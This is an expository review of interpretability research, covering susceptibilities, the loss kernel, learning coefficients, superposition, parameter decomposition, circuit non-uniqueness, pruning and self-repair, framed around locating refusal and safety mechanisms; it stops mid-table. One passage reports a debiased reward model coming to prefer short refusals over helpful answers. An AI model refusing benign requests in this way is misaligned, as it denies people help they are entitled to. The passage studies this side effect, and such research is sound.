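Susceptibilities connect parts of a network to data more directly. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to estimate, without retraining the model, how the expected loss associated with one component would change if the training data shifted slightly towards a particular kind of text. The susceptibility equals minus the covariance of two quantities under small random changes to the weights: the overall loss as the component's weights vary, and the loss on the chosen text relative to the overall loss. After standardisation, a negative value suggests that the component helps to predict the text, and a positive value suggests that it hinders prediction.

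Baker and colleagues computed these susceptibilities for a transformer with 3 million parameters and looked for the main patterns of variation across heads and pieces of text. The largest pattern, which concerned where words begin and end, explained 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. The next explained only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it separated the five heads of the known induction circuit from all the others in all four networks they trained. This is impressive for a method that was given no information about which heads to look for, though earlier work had already identified the circuit, so the researchers could recognise it. Susceptibilities had very little correlation with the effect of ablating a head, so a strong susceptibility is not evidence that the head is necessary.

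The loss kernel compares inputs instead of components. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, make small random changes to all the weights, keep the overall loss low and record whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together. In theory, their covariance is zero if the network handles the two inputs with entirely separate weights. They trained a transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with different input symbols for each, and compared 10,000 problems. Covariances were close to zero between tasks and much larger within a task. When one problem was drawn at random from each task, a single score based on the changes in loss ranked the two in the correct order 93.1% of the time. In an image classifier, the kernel's grouping of 10,000 photographs resembled a standard hierarchy of categories, with dogs near other mammals and animals apart from objects.

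A researcher could use the kernel to investigate whether refusals of fraud requests and refusals of weapons requests depend on the same weights, but it would not identify those weights. A covariance of zero would also be weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because effects in opposite directions can cancel. Adam and colleagues could not confirm that their arithmetic model used separate mechanisms.

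### An application to reward models

Researchers have come closest to applying susceptibilities to safety training in work on reward models. A reward model scores answers, and developers train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Many reward models give higher scores to long or elaborately formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to reduce this bias in a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training comparisons would change the model's losses on a benchmark, calculated weights that should reduce the bias, and retrained the model with them.

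Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer had it, and overall accuracy barely changed. To test safety, the benchmark includes requests that a model should refuse and others that sound risky but deserve an answer. Accuracy stayed above 92% at every level of difficulty when refusing was correct. It fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when answering was correct and the answer was more elaborate than the refusal, because the reward model had become much more likely to prefer a refusal to a helpful answer.

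The researchers traced most of this damage to a small class of training comparisons, highlighting 2,112 in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the cause by ablation. The data weights they had calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly on a Llama model, which has a different architecture. The method therefore located a safety-relevant side effect in the training data, but not in the network's weights.

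### How far to trust the estimates

The mathematics of the coefficient is exact, but its application to trained networks is less certain. Gradient descent doesn't choose weights according to Bayesian probabilities, and the evidence that it behaves like Bayesian inference comes mainly from small models. Estimating the coefficient also requires assuming that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which Wang and colleagues say researchers have no clear way to confirm. They trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values. Baker and colleagues say the effect of the random walk's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

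In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that, under standard settings, the random walk moved each weight in the language model Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. An estimate from such a walk no longer describes the neighbourhood of the trained model. When they strengthened the pull enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected little except the pull.

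They therefore used small random changes that left the predictions nearly intact. When the changes were about 2.5% of a weight's typical size, the average loss was typically within 0.04% of what curvature alone would give, so terms like w⁴ made almost no difference at that scale. This weakens the practical case for replacing the Hessian, but not the mathematical one. The estimated number of constrained directions also kept growing as Ji and colleagues tightened the tolerance. For this model, at least, the effective parameter count depends on ε, and no single value stands out.

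Researchers have also not yet shown that they can use the coefficient to predict a transition before it happens, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research. The survey reports that changes in the coefficient during training coincide with known stages of development, but that researchers have matched the two only afterwards.

### Degeneracy and the location of safety

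Singular learning theory does not settle whether a safety property can be localized in a network. The network (a + b)x computes 6x both at (a, b) = (6, 0), where one weight produces the whole function, and at (3, 3), where the two weights contribute equally. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both points. It measures how many nearby parameter settings compute nearly the same function, so it can't be used to tell whether a behaviour is concentrated in a few weights or spread across many.

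Restricted coefficients can sometimes identify a weight that needs protection but that ablation misses. At (6, 0), setting b to zero has no effect because b is already zero. But if we hold a at 6 and vary b, the loss is b², so the coefficient for b alone is 1/2. Changing b can therefore alter the function, so freezing a is not enough to protect it. In a real network, very many weights can alter refusal if they move far enough, so a nonzero coefficient does little to narrow the search.

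A zero coefficient can also be misleading. Ji and colleagues give the example f(a, b) = a + b − ab at (1, 1). If either weight stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the other's value, so both restricted coefficients are zero and ablating either weight alone changes nothing. Setting both to zero changes the output from 1 to 0. Detecting the mechanism therefore requires varying both weights together, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of weights.

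The learning coefficient also does not measure the size of an effect. Suppose a weight w has a trained value of 1, and the loss around that value is s²(w − 1)²/2. The coefficient is 1/2 for any positive s, but setting the weight to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which may be negligible or enormous depending on s.

Ji and colleagues compared the two kinds of measurement on a task in which Pythia-1B had to close nested brackets. They estimated a coefficient for each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs and ablated each one separately. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. A group of eight heads in the first layer behaved much like the weights in a + b − ab, in that removing all eight did far more damage than the separate removals would suggest. During training, changes in the heads' summed curvature had a correlation of 0.71 with changes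 in the summed damage from removing them one at a time, but only 0.03 with changes in the damage from removing all eight together.

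## Small networks where the right answer can be checked

Nobody knows which parts of Pythia-1B close a nested bracket, so researchers have no known answer to check a proposed one against. Very small networks allow this kind of check. Researchers can train some of them on tasks that leave little doubt about the mechanism, and for others they can list and test every possible explanation of the network's behaviour.

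### More features than neurons

Looking for a behaviour in single neurons makes most sense if each neuron represents one feature, meaning one property of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed why a network might not work this way. They trained small networks to pass a list of features through a layer with fewer neurons than features, and then to reproduce the list. Each feature was sparse, meaning it was zero on most inputs. The networks learned to represent more features than they had neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

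Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the network as

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, and the weight matrix W turns it into the activations of the hidden neurons. Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, turns the activations back into a list, and b is a set of adjustable offsets. In networks of certain sizes, the directions form a regular polygon.

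With three features and two neurons, the polygon is a triangle. The directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced 120 degrees apart. We can set b to zero. If only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the two neurons have activations −0.5 and 0.87. The network computes how far this point lies along each of the three directions and gets −0.5, 1 and −0.5. After the ReLU, the output is (0, 1, 0), which is correct.

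The overlap causes errors when several features are active together. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If all three have the value 1, their directions cancel and the output is zero. This interference matters little when features are sparse. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with an active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share rises to 57%.

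The table gives the output after deleting either neuron.

| Active feature | Intact network | Without neuron 1 | Without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.75, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.75) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |

Deleting neuron 1 erases feature 1 and weakens the other two by a quarter. Deleting neuron 2 makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable. If feature 2 stood for a harmful request, an experimenter might call neuron 2 a safety neuron, although feature 3 depends on it just as much. Feature 1 appears to have its own neuron only because of the triangle's orientation. Rotating all three directions by 45 degrees leaves the function unchanged, by a symmetry like the ones inside attention heads. Each feature then still has a direction, but none lines up with a neuron.

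Knowing a feature's direction is not enough to remove that feature alone, either. In this example, neuron 1 is the direction of feature 1, and removing it weakens the other features by a quarter. The weights separate the features more cleanly. The first column of W contains the two weights that connect feature 1 to the neurons, and setting that column to zero erases feature 1 without changing features 2 and 3.

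This works because each feature has its own input. Deeper in a network, a layer's inputs are the activations of earlier neurons, each of which may represent several features, so a single weight may also serve several features.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the rows of its weight matrix are (3, 1) and (1, 3). It receives the input (1, 1) when a request is harmful and (1, −1) when a request is in French, and the two never occur together. Zeroing any of the four weights changes the layer's output for both inputs. But the matrix is the sum of two simpler ones. One has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and responds only to harmful requests. The other has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and responds only to requests in French.

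| Input | Original output | After zeroing the top-left weight | After subtracting the harmful-request matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (1, 4) | (0, 0) |
| French request, (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (−1, −2) | (2, −2) |

Each of the simpler matrices has rank one, so it responds to a single direction in its input and writes a single direction to its output. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for finding such pieces automatically. For Braun and colleagues, the components must add up to the network's original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each component should be simple, with low rank and weights in few layers. They regard a set of components that meets all three conditions as a description of the network's mechanisms.

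The second condition refers to the inputs in the training data, so the best split depends on them. If the layer above received only (1, 0) or (0, 1), the best split of the same weights would instead be into the two columns of the matrix. Components are therefore defined relative to a dataset, and a researcher who wants components for refusal has to decide which requests to include.

Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output for a given input. It keeps only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. On the superposition network, with either 5 features in 2 neurons or 40 features in 10, APD found one component for each feature. Standard matrix factorisations could not have done this, because they give at most as many components as there are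 neurons. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 7 to 11% too small.

A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that had learned to compute 100 functions, each equal to x + ReLU(x) for a different input. APD found a component for each function, and each component was spread over several neurons. When the researchers removed half of the components, the output barely changed if the component for the active input remained, but the error rose sharply if they had removed it. Some components also partly computed a second function, and this happened more often when the neurons were in two layers.

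*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient estimates with actual ablations. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains a small network to predict how important each piece is on each input, from 0 to 1. It then shrinks the pieces at random. A piece with importance 0.2 may end up at anything from 20% to 100% of its size, and the decomposed network's output should stay the same. A penalty pushes the importance scores towards zero. On the superposition networks, SPD recovered the directions to three decimal places and the sizes to within about 3%. Repeat runs on the basic networks with different random seeds gave the same result.

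### Whether the components are unique

The two methods gave different results for the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. Both split the weights going into the neurons into 100 components, one for each function. For the weights coming out of the neurons, APD also produced 100 components, while SPD produced one that used all 50 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues originally thought that either answer was possible. They now think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen setting, since SPD reconstructs the network's computations more cleanly and fits their theoretical predictions better. They are probably right, but they had to argue for it because they could not work out how many mechanisms the network used just from knowing its task.

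SPD's result also depends on the size of the penalty. When the penalty was too strong, reconstruction error was high and the output weights split into roughly one piece for each function, much as they did with APD. When it was too weak, several pieces were active for each function in the input weights. In a large network with many possible settings and no known answer, a researcher would have only signs such as high reconstruction error to tell whether the penalty was set badly.

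Some of the ambiguity is harmless. SPD represents the large output component as 50 rank-one pieces, which Bushnaq and colleagues note need not align with any particular set of directions. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical piece, but also of two diagonal ones. If the network always uses the pieces together, only the group as a whole is identifiable, and it doesn't matter how the group is split.

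Redundancy is a more serious problem. Suppose either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce a refusal. SPD looks for a set of important components such that any of the others can be removed, in any combination. The set containing only A and the set containing only B both pass this test. If the two are equally simple, the criteria don't favour either. A decomposition may then list A as necessary and B as unused, although removing A would have no effect while B is present.

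### From toy models to a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models (2025)* applied SPD to transformers. In a toy transformer trained to continue repeated sequences, SPD recovered the expected two-step copying mechanism. In GPT-2 small, removing one or two rank-one pieces lowered the probability of "golf" after a prompt about Tiger Woods and left unrelated facts largely intact. The evaluation was qualitative, and the paper notes that the right answer is hard to establish even for toy transformers.

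*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applies the newest version of the method, VPD, to an entire small language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. The decomposition allowed for 38,912 rank-one pieces. The model used 9,972 of them, and an average of 205 were important at any one position in the text. The test is stricter than in SPD, which shrinks the supposedly unimportant pieces at random. VPD also searches for the combination of shrinkages that does the most damage.

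With random shrinkage, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original model had after about 27% of its training. With only the important pieces switched on, it did as well as the original had after 8 to 12%. The adversarial test, which searches for the worst combination of pieces, was much harder to pass. Braun and colleagues measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. The divergence was 0.83 after a 20-step search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations of "unimportant" pieces matter a great deal. Braun and colleagues argue that a decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but anyone who wants to certify that the remaining weights cannot affect a behaviour has to consider the worst case.

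The number of pieces in use hardly changed when the researchers made between half and four times as many available. In transcoders, a competing method that replaces a layer with a larger set of simple units, the number of units in use grew with the number available. This is good evidence that VPD does not keep dividing the network into finer pieces, but it does not show that two runs would find the same pieces, as convergent identifiability requires.

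VPD's results are also evidence against treating attention heads as natural units. Most of the query and key pieces had weights in every head of their layer, and the researchers traced several behaviours, such as attending to the previous word, across multiple heads. A search for "safety heads" could miss a mechanism spread across heads in this way, or find only part of it.

As a proof of concept, Braun and colleagues also used the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons. In their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they say parameter decomposition is more or less ready for models that people care about. Applying it to RealSafe-R1-7B, the safety-trained model in the transplant experiments, would be a large step, because that model has about 100 times as many parameters as the one they decomposed.

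### Listing every explanation

Parameter decomposition gives one answer per run. In a small enough network, researchers can instead look for all the answers that pass a given test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that compute simple logical functions. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

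Méloux and colleagues tested two common strategies in interpretability research. In one, a researcher looks for a circuit and then works out what it computes. To test this strategy, they listed the possible subnetworks and checked whether each one still computed XOR when the rest of the network was deleted. For every circuit that passed, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations.

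Alternatively, a researcher can start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, XOR is "A or B, but not both", so some neurons might represent "A or B" and others "A and B". The researcher then tests this with activation patching. If the neurons have these roles, patching them should change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts.

| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
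| Passed in the XOR example | 85 circuits with 45,543 interpretations | 159 mappings of two algorithms onto neurons |
| Median number, hidden layers of 2 neurons | 38 | 8 |
| Median number, hidden layers of 5 neurons | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network in the experiment on size had exactly one circuit with one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so the part they searched was still tiny.

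The numbers are less alarming because they include formulas that differ only in how they label the same information. In another XOR network, the researchers tried 56 formulas and found four that fitted, with 12 mappings in total. The four form two pairs. In each pair, one formula has a neuron represent "A or B" and the other has the same neuron represent "neither A nor B", which is the same information with the labels reversed. Merging the pairs leaves two formulas and six mappings. These still differ meaningfully, because two neurons in the first hidden layer both carry "A or B" and either can fill that role.

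The interpretations of circuits have a similar problem. One circuit in that network had 24 interpretations. In two of them, the output neuron receives the same signals, P and Q, but computes "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other. These differ only when P and Q are both 0, which none of the four possible inputs causes. The circuits also overlap, because the test doesn't require a circuit to be as small as possible. The complete network passes, and so can a working circuit with a useless neuron added.

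Méloux and colleagues tested other explanations for the large counts. Training to a much lower loss modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the average number of circuits, from 52 to 29, but the average number of interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400. Training one network on several logical functions reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A network that has to compute more functions has less spare capacity, so this suggests that the counts partly reflect how easy XOR is.

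They also discuss whether uniqueness matters. An explanation may be good enough if a researcher can use it to predict and control the network, but not for an inspector, who needs to know whether a less harmless explanation fits equally well.

### Different circuits, same mechanism

If a search finds two different circuits in a network, they may be two mechanisms or two descriptions of the same one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after A B C D, some other words and then A B C, the answer is D. They used common words in some prompts and rarer ones in others, which changes the input but not the task.

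They looked for circuits with ACDC, a method that tests each connection between a model's components by replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt, then removes the connection if this has little effect on the output. They ran three searches per model for each of four frequency bands and three for a mixed control condition, which gave 15 circuits per model, or 75 in all.

In the largest model, nearly all the variation between circuits came from the search itself. Circuits for different frequency bands had an average IoU of 0.37, while two searches on the *same* band gave an average of 0.39. The band had a small but statistically reliable effect in all five models.

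The differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of connections common to all five conditions, which in the largest model was too small to do the task well. Adding the connections found only in one band's circuit raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others. Adding connections shared by three or four conditions also closed almost all of the gap. These two sets of added connections do not overlap, so the core can be completed in more than one way.

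The core contained most of the attention heads known to carry out this kind of copying. In every model above 70 million parameters, replacing the activations at the final position with those from a prompt in another band also made the output follow the replacement at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a difference when one exists. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring the model to copy from the prompt and the other to recall a memorised answer. They first confirmed by ablation that the rules depended on different components in six of the models. The circuits that ACDC then found for the two rules had an overlap (IoU) of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to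 one rule did not improve performance on the other.

This partly answers Méloux and colleagues. Much of the variety among circuits can disappear when researchers compare what the circuits do. But the circuits' connections are still not unique, and those connections are what a researcher changes by freezing or deleting weights. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence directly supports two explanations, that the search is unstable and that several small circuits work equally well. They could not establish whether the models contain independent parallel routes. When they corrupted a circuit's connections and left the rest of the model intact, the model answered at most one of 225 prompts correctly, so they found no sign of a complete second circuit elsewhere.

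Circuits also transferred imperfectly between common and rarer words. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to size, because the rare-word circuits had more connections. Circuits again transferred well on a second task, matching "is" or "are" to the subject of a sentence. But there the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the pattern reversed in four of the five models.

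Their results also show that a circuit's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. Many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including connections that the search rejected. This looser test raised the accuracy of the common core in the largest model by 0.85, making a badly incomplete circuit look almost complete.

### Different mechanisms, same circuit

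The opposite mistake is to find one circuit and conclude that there is only one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately produced this mistake in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They mixed addition with remembering which object is in which box in one dataset, then searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything ablated.

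| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit combines two mechanisms, which can be seen from its connections but not from its score. It shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the boxes circuit, and 28% with both.

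Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made several versions of each of four tasks, for instance by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and found a circuit for each version in up to three models. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each circuit worked on the other version's examples. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that recalled the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position, but only 0.27 on the eighth.

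The 7 pairs are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way failure is ambiguous, since one mechanism may include the other or the two may overlap. The copying experiments suggest that one circuit may also have kept more connections. This is less likely to explain Rai and colleagues' results, because they compared circuits of equal size, each with 5% of the model's connections. Even so, circuits of equal size can differ in how much they contain of what the other version needs.

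The researchers propose sorting examples by which connections seem to matter for each one, then searching for a circuit within each group. The groups' circuits had distinct patterns of faithfulness, even though the method had no labels for the tasks or versions. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms that need further testing.

The two studies are compatible. Changing word frequency left the copying mechanism intact, while changing the structure of a task sometimes led the model to use a different mechanism. Structural overlap could not have revealed this by itself. The 7 pairs whose circuits each failed on the other's examples had a median IoU of 0.45, higher than the 0.37 for interchangeable circuits in Pythia-1.4B. The models and search methods differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they show why researchers need to test each circuit on the other's examples.

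### What should hold in larger models

Superposition should occur in large language models, because they have to represent far more features than they have neurons in a layer, and most of those features are absent from any given text. The triangle is less likely to appear there, because it depends on features being equally important and independent of one another, whereas features in real text differ in importance and are correlated.

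Large language models should also have several valid circuits for one behaviour, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found this in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The hundreds of thousands of explanations found in the XOR networks may not carry over. Many of them are relabellings or depend on signals that never occur, and an experimenter working on a language model can rule out some of these by testing many more inputs than the four that XOR allows. It is hard to say whether the number would then be higher or lower than in the XOR networks. In the small networks, explanations multiplied as the network grew and became fewer as it learned more tasks, and a large language model is much larger and has learned many more tasks.

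Parameter decomposition recovers mechanisms almost perfectly in these networks, probably because they are small and their tasks are simple. The method was already much less exact in a model with 67 million parameters, where nobody could check the result against a known answer.

None of these experiments involved refusal. The closest comparison is with the tasks that Rai and colleagues varied, where asking about the eighth object in a list instead of the first was enough to make a circuit fail. Harmful requests vary far more, so a single circuit for refusal could well be a mixture, and a high faithfulness score would not reveal it.

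## Pruning and self-repair experiments on general abilities

Researchers have pruned neural networks since about 1990, setting some weights to zero to make them smaller and cheaper to run. Pruning also shows how much of a network is redundant, meaning that the network performs as well without it. Some researchers now prune weights to find which ones produce harmful responses, but most of the evidence on redundancy concerns general abilities, such as recognising images and predicting text.

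### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018) found in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a small part of a network can often learn a task as well as the whole network. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained again. They repeated this over many rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time. One of their networks for recognising handwritten digits had 266,000 weights. With 21% of them left, it reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% earlier than the full network did, and with only 3.6% left, it still performed about as well.

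The starting values mattered too. When Frankle and Carbin gave the surviving connections new random values, the 21% network took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. They compared a large network to a collection of lottery tickets because the more weights a network has, the more likely it is to contain a "winning ticket", a subnetwork whose starting values suit the task.

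A winning ticket is sufficient for the task after retraining, but it need not be the only one. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested three ways of choosing tickets, including a one-round version of Frankle and Carbin's. They chose which weights to keep using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained on the real images. Separately, they kept the number of surviving weights in each layer but randomized their positions. Neither change lowered the final accuracy.

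The researchers then chose the positions of the remaining weights at random from the start, with simple rules for how many weights each layer should keep. The unpruned image classifier VGG19 is 93.70% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. With 90% of its weights removed, it reached 93.66% with a lottery ticket and 93.77% with a random one. With 95% removed, the figures were 93.39% and 93.42%. So many different subnetworks could learn this task, and a researcher who found one would learn little about where the ability had to be.

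Positions matter under some conditions. Su and colleagues found that one method, which resets the weights to their values from partway through training, did worse after they shuffled the positions. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) also reports tickets that consistently outperform shuffled versions, especially when few weights remain.

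All of these experiments retrain the network after pruning it, so they show which parts could learn the task, not which parts the original network used. This still matters for protecting a behaviour, because later training can move an ability to weights that did not previously produce it.

### Pruning language models

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) ran a similar comparison on BERT, an early transformer, using nine language tasks. They removed attention heads and MLPs as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original score, and called what remained a "good" subnetwork. They compared it with a random subnetwork of the same size and with a "bad" one, built mainly from the parts they had removed. They then restored each subnetwork's pre-trained weights and fine-tuned it again.

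The random subnetworks mostly did as well as the good ones. The bad ones averaged 0.67, far above the 0.42 from always giving the most common answer and close to the 0.68 of an older kind of language model. However, most of the good subnetworks contained over half of the model, so Prasanna and colleagues had to add some of the good parts to the bad subnetworks to make them the same size. When they pruned individual weights instead of heads and MLPs, the bad subnetworks averaged only 0.51, so the paper's title overstates the result.

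The good subnetworks also varied between runs. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the search five times for each task, changing only the random starting values of a small output layer. Agreement about which heads survived ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the search could have removed many of them with about equal success.

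Larger language models also have spare weights, though how many depends on the task. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier evidence that developers can remove 30 to 50% of the weights without retraining. But *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues) argues that removing small, seemingly unnecessary weights steadily and irreversibly harms performance on difficult tasks.

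### Self-repair

A pruned network can also keep an ability without retraining, because the remaining parts respond differently even though their weights are unchanged. This is called self-repair, and it happens within a single run of the model.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. The model converts the final total into a score, or logit, for every possible next word, so researchers can calculate how much each layer directly adds to a particular word's score. If a layer adds 2 and nothing else changes, removing it should lower the score by 2.

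McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Hydra Effect* on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They recorded each layer's contribution to the model's preferred answer, then replaced one attention layer's output with its output from an unrelated prompt and recorded the contributions again. In one example, when they replaced the attention output of layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more. The contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers that had been lowering the preferred answer's score now lowered it less.

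In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 2 points would lower the score by only about 0.6. An experimenter who looked only at the final score would greatly underestimate the layer's direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The amount of repair varied widely from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes the correct word's score rose after they disabled a head that had been raising it.

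They do not think self-repair ruins the search for circuits. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if ablation misses a large fraction of their effect. This argument is reasonable when repair is partial, but it fails when repair is nearly complete or when some parts are repaired much more than others.

### Causes of self-repair

Some self-repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda give a formula for this:

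change in score = (r − 1) × original score − r × head's contribution

Here r is the size of the stream before the removal divided by its size afterwards, and the formula assumes that the removed head contributes nothing. With an original score of 10, a head contribution of 0.5 and an r of 1.02, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

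Another cause of self-repair is erasure, in which a later part of the network cancels some of what an earlier part wrote. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron, reacting to that head, subtracts 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but the neurons involved changed between prompts.

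Later heads may also do work that earlier heads have not done. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers try to improve the model's current guess. If an early head has already copied the right name into the residual stream, later heads that could copy it add nothing. If the early head is missing, they copy the name instead. But heads that perform some basic operations, such as attending to the previous word, do not seem to have such replacements.

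McGrath and colleagues ruled out an earlier explanation, that networks learn self-repair from dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which could teach the other parts to compensate, but their model repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout. They speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident and so rewards spare capacity.

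More recent work gives erasure a larger role. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened these neurons' signal in steps, then reversed it, and measured how later parts of the model responded. The responses followed a straight line for 68 of the 81 later parts tested, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons even in the undamaged model. A backup that switches on only in an emergency would not respond until the signal became weak enough. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response.

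This is good evidence that most of the apparent repair on this task is opposition that was already there. It is weaker evidence that the same explanation covers all self-repair, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 parts for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and such parts are especially likely to directly influence the verdict.

Neighbouring layers also partly reverse each other's output in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this in five of seven model families, and found that the correction grows roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's output. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, yet it does repair itself, so this kind of correction can't fully explain self-repair.

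*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates some of these causes in GPT-2 XL. After the researchers removed ten heads, self-repair restored 0.97 points of the score margin between the right answer and its competitor. About half of this, 0.51 points, came from the combined response of parts other than the known suppressing heads. Larger models do not necessarily repair themselves better, even though they have more weights to spare. Self-repair offset most of the contribution lost to damage in a model with 410 million parameters, but a much smaller share in one with 12 billion.

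### Removing parts one at a time and together

GPT-2 small has a well-studied example of backup heads. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's margin in favour of the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

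An imaginary network with four parts shows how such a result can mislead an experimenter. Part A adds 3 to the score for the right answer and part C adds 1. Part B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2.5 if A is missing. Part D never does anything.

| Parts removed | Score | Fall in score |
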